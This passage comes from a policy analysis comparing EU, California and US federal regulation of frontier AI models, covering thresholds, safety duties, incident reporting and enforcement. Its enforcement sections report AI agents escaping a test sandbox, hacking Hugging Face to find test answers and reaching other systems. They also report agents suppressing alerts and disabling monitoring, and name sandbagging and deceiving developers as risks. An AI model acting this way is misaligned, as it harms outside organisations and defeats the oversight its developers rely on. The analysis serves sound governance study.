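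Raising the computation threshold excludes models that have fallen behind the frontier, such as the start-up's in the example, but regulators need other criteria to cover small models that are dangerous. Commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, recommends exploring thresholds that take account of capability. The Commission, however, seems to be giving priority to the computation threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that put a review of that threshold among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list.

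The EU is better prepared than California for a small but powerful model, because its 10^25 FLOP threshold is only a presumption and the Commission can designate models below it. In California, a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOPs is outside SB 53 however capable it is. But the Commission can designate a model only if it learns about it, and the model must be general-purpose and comparable to the most advanced ones in capability or impact. A small model that could design a dangerous virus but do little else would fall outside both the EU's rules on general-purpose models and SB 53. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but neither the EU nor California adopted one.

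## What developers must do

The EU expects the developer of a frontier model to judge whether the model's risks are acceptable and to justify that judgement to a regulator. California requires a large developer to write its own safety plan, publish it and follow it. The federal government invites developers to let officials test their models. Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue from the previous example is about to train a new model using more than 10^26 FLOPs.

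### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties: to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can ask for, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 also requires providers in the top tier to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack.

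The Act contains little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for the top tier (the law firm AKD, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The transparency chapter comes with a standard form for the documentation (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

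Signing the Code is optional. Companies have the same legal duties under the Act whether or not they sign, but signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while others must show it some other way. The signatories in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Suppose the giant has signed the whole Code.

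### Before and during training

Under the EU's Code (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), a large developer must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the developer describes risk tiers and the safeguards each would require, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. During training, it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computation.

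California also requires a framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects it must cover, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The developer must publish the framework on its website but doesn't need anyone's approval for it.

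The federal government requires nothing at this stage. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified process that measures the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Measuring this ability reflects the danger more closely than measuring training computation, but a developer can't determine for itself whether its model is covered.

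### Before release

The Code's central duty is a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers.

The giant must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose. For each risk, it must describe how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and compare the result with its risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

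Suppose the giant sets three tiers for biological weapons. At the lowest, the model only repeats what textbooks contain; at the middle, it helps a trained biologist make a known agent; and at the highest, it guides a beginner through the whole process. If tests put the model at the middle tier, the giant must have the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier, and it must leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model or users find ways around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

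The Code has rules to stop companies from passing their own models too easily. Testers must try at least as hard as likely misusers would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and they must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. They must also have adequate time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company must also bring in evaluators who don't depend on it financially. It can do without them if the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

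The giant's security plans must cover dishonest insiders, outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and any other attackers it expects. For a leading laboratory, those would presumably include foreign intelligence services. A model less capable than one already free to download is exempt from the security rules, since thieves would gain little from stealing it.

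SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and to follow that process. It doesn't require any particular test before release.

The federal order offers the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", a selected group that gets the model early to strengthen its cyber defences. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

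Officials then had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that leading companies had discussed the framework at the White House, while smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as voluntary in form but noted that it sets up a review period managed by the government. A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review by a government that can stop its exports, as the directive to Anthropic showed.

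Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with CAISI in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Under these newer agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions give officials a better idea of what a model could do if someone disabled its safeguards. In June the White House pressed Meta to join the reviews too, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

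### At release

Both the EU and California require a report on the new model, but for different readers.

| | EU Model Report, under the Code | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | The public |
| Deadline | Release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office trusts the company's good faith and has an interim report | Before or at release |
| Reasons for releasing the model | A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions that would undermine it | None |
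| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | A summary of the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results |
| Outside evaluators | Their reports, where available, or a justification for using none | The extent of their involvement |
| Future development | The methods the company intends to use over the next six months | None |

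The random samples let officials check whether a company has described its tests fairly. The public sees much less, because the Code requires a signatory to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets it leave out commercially sensitive details. California is stricter about publication. A developer there may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

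Neither the June order nor the CAISI agreements oblige the giant to publish anything when it releases the model.

### In use

After release, the Code requires the large developer to monitor how people use the model and to give enough outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the Model Report when its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, and in most cases at least every six months for its most capable models.

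California requires a large frontier developer to review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model to write code and run experiments for months before anyone outside can try it.

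SB 53 is also more specific than the Code about whistleblowers. A frontier developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform its officers and directors of reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

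These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who came across the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The Code merely lists a policy against retaliation as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk, alongside the protections in the EU's general whistleblower law. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought existing protection left gaps and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for reports about AI, which it did in November 2025.

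### After an incident

| Regime | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU | Death of a person | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | AI Office |
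| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

The EU deadlines come from Measure 9.3 of the Code and run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay", so a top-tier developer that hasn't signed the safety chapter, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline. The California deadlines are in the statute and run from when the developer discovers the incident.

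After its first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. California allows but doesn't require a developer to amend its report.

A developer's reporting duties depend on how the law defines an incident as well as on its deadlines. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If the giant's model did the same and nobody was hurt, the giant would probably have nothing to report in California, because a loss of control counts there only if it causes death or bodily injury. The giant would have to report the incident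 if the model had deceived it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the Code, the company would have to report the same break-in within five days if it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. The company would have some room to argue that it didn't. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

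The June order doesn't require developers to report incidents, but it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### A company's own plan or an outside standard

According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. The statute only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties for assessments, so a developer could apparently write that it doesn't use them. Summaries sometimes make the law sound stricter. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, for instance, states that frameworks must include independent assessments.

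Under SB 53, a company could probably promise to test for biological risk once a year, using its own staff, and to release a model whenever its managers believe that the benefits outweigh the dangers. It would also have to address the other subjects on the list in its framework and do what it promised. The same framework would not meet the Code's requirements, because it has no measurable tiers, safety margin or outside evaluators, and because it would allow the company to release a new model months after its last test.

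A large developer that breaks its own framework violates California's statute, so a promise it once made voluntarily becomes enforceable when it goes into the framework. This also gives the developer a reason to promise less, or to write in terms so vague that nobody could prove it had broken them.

The EU doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Large developers define their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, but they have to justify that decision to the AI Office. Many of the Code's requirements also refer to the "state of the art", which the leading companies largely determine through their own research. The EU standard is therefore partly set by industry, though a weaker company can't avoid it by describing weaker practices.

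### Companies that already do most of it

The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, according to the law's own findings. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* makes a similar argument about the federal level, pointing out that frontier developers have adopted voluntary commitments and work with CAISI. If this is right, the rules might change little.

SB 53 probably adds little work for a giant developer. The developer can use a system card, the document that companies often publish with a new model, as its transparency report if the card contains the required information. The new tasks are mostly the summaries about internal use, the incident reports and the whistleblower channel. The Code requires more that companies don't normally provide than SB 53 does, such as an unredacted justification for each release, random samples from the tests and forecasts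 of future capabilities.

But companies haven't always kept to their usual practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A delay like that would now violate SB 53 if the model were above California's threshold. Once the law requires a practice, a company also can't legally drop it when a competitor gets ahead, and new developers that never adopted it have to follow it too.

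The difference between the EU and California would matter most if the giant's new model failed its own safety test just as a rival was about to release a better model. In California, the giant could change its framework to permit the release. The public would find out, because the giant would have to summarise the test results when it released the model and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days of changing it. But SB 53 wouldn't prevent the release. Under the Code, the giant would have to reduce the risk first or persuade the AI Office that its new criteria were sound.

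### Stricter duties in state laws

The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, a rule closer to the EU's test of acceptable risk than anything in SB 53. Its shutdown requirement would have applied even before training began. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

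The bill also applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the computers it was using. This would have helped the state find developers that hadn't come forward. SB 53 doesn't impose these duties, so California relies on developers to recognise that the law applies to them.

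An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text does not require them. New York initially passed an audit requirement in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but removed it after months of negotiation in which the industry had a strong influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The amended RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

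Illinois kept the audit requirement in Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill that the legislature passed also set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups objected (Particle News, *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*).

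| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties for computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. This is an improvement, since a regulator that reads only a company's own account may not notice a skipped test. But the auditors check compliance with the company's own framework, as the NYU Stern Center points out. The company in the earlier example, with its yearly test and trusting managers, could therefore pass an Illinois audit every year.

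The White House has since secured a voluntary promise of audits. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives all the reports. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

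If these companies keep to that date, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. California still has no such requirement. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. He said AI companies should police themselves, and the signatories will develop the safety standards together.

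## Enforcement powers, penalties and first cases

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer directly, while California's Attorney General has to sue and persuade a court to impose a penalty. No US federal official can penalise a company for refusing to have its model tested before release. These powers had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

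### How the Commission can act

If the European Commission suspected that a company's model gave beginners usable instructions for making a biological weapon, it would probably start by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the technical documentation the company has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

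Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel (ai-act-law.eu). It must first consult the AI Board, in which the member states are represented. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including the source code. Draft procedural rules extended this access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. In the example, officials could try to extract the weapon instructions themselves instead of relying on the company's tests.

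Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to meet its basic duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article doesn't expressly set that condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The company can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

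These are called requests, but a company that ignores one risks a fine. *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the rules on models;
- fails to supply a document or information, or supplies something incorrect, incomplete or misleading;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

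The Commission can therefore punish obstruction without first proving that the model is dangerous (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply.

### What the fines could amount to

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. The 3% figure sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, or about eleven days' turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 37.5% of its turnover and could bankrupt it.

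A short, careless delay in sending documents would probably draw a fine far below the €1.2 billion ceiling. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. The company can also challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

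The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, but its record under other digital laws gives some idea of how large its fines might be. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. That law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Apple would have been more than €30 billion. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the maximum under the AI rules, the company with €40 billion in turnover would pay less than €20 million. The Commission could impose a larger fraction if a model endangered lives.

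Withdrawal could cost more than the fine. If the company earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, and all of that depends on one model, it would lose €10 billion in revenue a year while the model is off the market. The loss would match the €1.2 billion fine after a little over six weeks.

California's penalties are small by comparison. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The company with €40 billion in turnover takes in €1 million about every 13 minutes, and the Attorney General would have to prove well over a thousand violations to reach the EU's ceiling. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a court might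 have to decide whether a report that is thirty days late is one violation or thirty.

### An early allegation under SB 53

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. It said OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed this model couldn't, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous"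 and that it had no definitive test of such independence.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a plan that the company wrote itself. To win a penalty, the state would have to establish what OpenAI's framework meant and then prove that OpenAI had broken it. The company could argue that it knows best what it meant. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

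### What federal agencies can do

CAISI's model tests are voluntary, so a developer that declines them faces no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has broader but less direct powers. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries, including AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

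The FTC could therefore sue a company that advertised its testing as secure while knowing it wasn't, or one that promised customers it would submit every model to CAISI and secretly didn't. But it can't treat a refusal to take part as an offence in itself.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone. In 2025 it asked major technology companies how they protect users of chatbot companions, especially minors, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). It normally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but once it has obtained an order against the company, it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach. This makes the FTC better at policing repeated false promises than at preventing a single catastrophe.

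| | European Commission | California Attorney General | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, with fines for incomplete answers | Yes, by subpoena | The FTC can, in consumer protection matters |
| Test a model | Yes, under Article 92 | No power under SB 53 | CAISI can, if the developer agrees |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, under Article 93 | Only through a court | By export order, as in June 2026 |
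| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation under SB 53 | None for refusing a test |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and placed the models in a supposedly isolated environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting this environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They had reasoned that the answers to their test might be stored there. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

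KQED reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, which is probably right because nobody was hurt and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so KQED is wrong that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could protect established companies from newer competitors that can't afford the extra staff and technology, but that they might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez,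 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The concern about competitors would be weaker if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

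The suit is based on older laws, not SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people at once. Officials more often use nuisance law against problems such as pollution.

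Bonta's first main accusation is that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The second is that it misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

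These accusations fit older law better than SB 53. SB 53 imposes no general duty to test models safely, and it penalizes only specific listed failures. Under the older Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to change how it operates. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants such an order and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

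The size of the penalty is harder to predict, because judges have wide discretion over both the number of violations and the amount. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but a single deceptive practice can involve very many violations. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, well above the EU's ceiling of €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in turnover.

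SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over practices that are unlawful under another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework. The state would have to show that the policies were part of that framework. A later incident may also fit SB 53's definitions better than the break-in does. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which sounds more like the deception that developers have to report.

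The suit is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 is strict. A state with no frontier AI law could bring much of the same case under its own consumer and nuisance laws. Pennsylvania, which has no such law, joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

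OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes him calling the company's response extensive and transparent. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. In August, it had already announced that it was improving the isolation of its tests, restricting internet access and using more computing power for monitoring, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

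Pusateri is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. This would matter if a court had to decide what precautions are reasonable in the industry, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI's statements about its testing were misleading. His claim of transparency also conflicts with Bonta's account of the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a little public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The court has not yet decided which account is correct.

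In the EU, answers like those might have led to a fine on their own. If OpenAI had given them in response to a lawful request under Article 91, the Commission could have fined it for supplying incomplete information without proving anything about the break-in.

### Private enforcement

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. The groups want to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, among the plaintiffs. The complaint cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar incidents in which models acted without human control, including a false report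 to the Philadelphia police. Citing the companies' own warnings, the plaintiffs argue that the developers know their systems could cause catastrophe and have no reliable way to control them.

Only the Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, so the groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which also allows private suits. They can't seek civil penalties under that law, and they have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by ruling that staff time diverted to respond to a practice can count as a loss. But the groups are asking for far more than Bonta is. A court may be willing to order safer testing but reluctant to stop five companies from developing new models, because judges often prefer to leave such decisions to legislators.

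The AI Act gives private parties a smaller role. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, but the Office decides how to respond.

### The response in Washington

Members of both parties introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm". They cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill would give the federal government direct power over dangerous models inside the country. SB 53 doesn't give California that power, and the June export directive was aimed at access by foreign nationals and shut out Americans only as a side effect.

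Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, but to little avail, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Existing criminal law is hard to apply here. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But the Act's main offences require knowledge or intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against employees who didn't know what their agents were doing.

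### Whether the EU is slow

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator on the day the Commission's powers took effect. The response to the break-in gives only limited support to the possible criticism that the EU has strict rules but is slow to enforce them.

The Commission gained its powers twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. By then it had held its powers for 124 days and had not opened a formal case. California filed its suit 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which made it faster than the Commission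 by only a few weeks. Its suit was against one company, while the EU was looking into two.

California has to win in court before it can collect a penalty, and OpenAI can appeal. The Commission can impose a fine itself and defend it in court later. Its case against Apple took about thirteen months from the opening of the investigation to the fine. At that pace, any fine from an investigation opened in December 2026 would come in January 2028.

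The Commission may also have a harder case to make. The break-in happened in July, before the Commission's power to fine took effect, so OpenAI could argue that the power doesn't cover it. Some lawyers also argue that the Act exempts such testing as research. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after 2 August, or against misleading answers to its questions.

Staffing is a better reason to doubt that the EU will enforce its rules quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Epoch AI has identified 33 models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If three people spent 20 working days testing each model for each of the four risks in the Code of Practice, the tests would take 7,920 working days, about as many as 36 people work in a year. That would leave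 no time to read companies' reports or investigate incidents. The unit can hire outside experts and doesn't have to test every model, so it will probably concentrate on a few. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, but they don't have to evaluate models, and they could wait for an incident before choosing whom to investigate.

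## How each regime treats research and open models

The EU's AI Act exempts scientific research and product development. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, and US export law does not restrict university research that the researchers are free to publish. The EU's exemption is the most disputed because OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The EU's exemptions for research and development

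Article 2(6) of the Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but the Act still covers "testing in real world conditions". The AI Omnibus changed neither paragraph, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

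A university group that trains a model to study how neural networks store facts, and uses it only in its own laboratory, is exempt under Article 2(6). A company that builds a diagnostic tool is exempt under Article 2(8) until it sells the tool or tries it on patients. In a hospital, it can be hard to tell where development ends. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, installing the tool only for technical checks unrelated to its clinical purpose may still count as development. The article also describes ways to abuse the exemption, such as running the trial offshore or feeding live data into a supposedly simulated environment.

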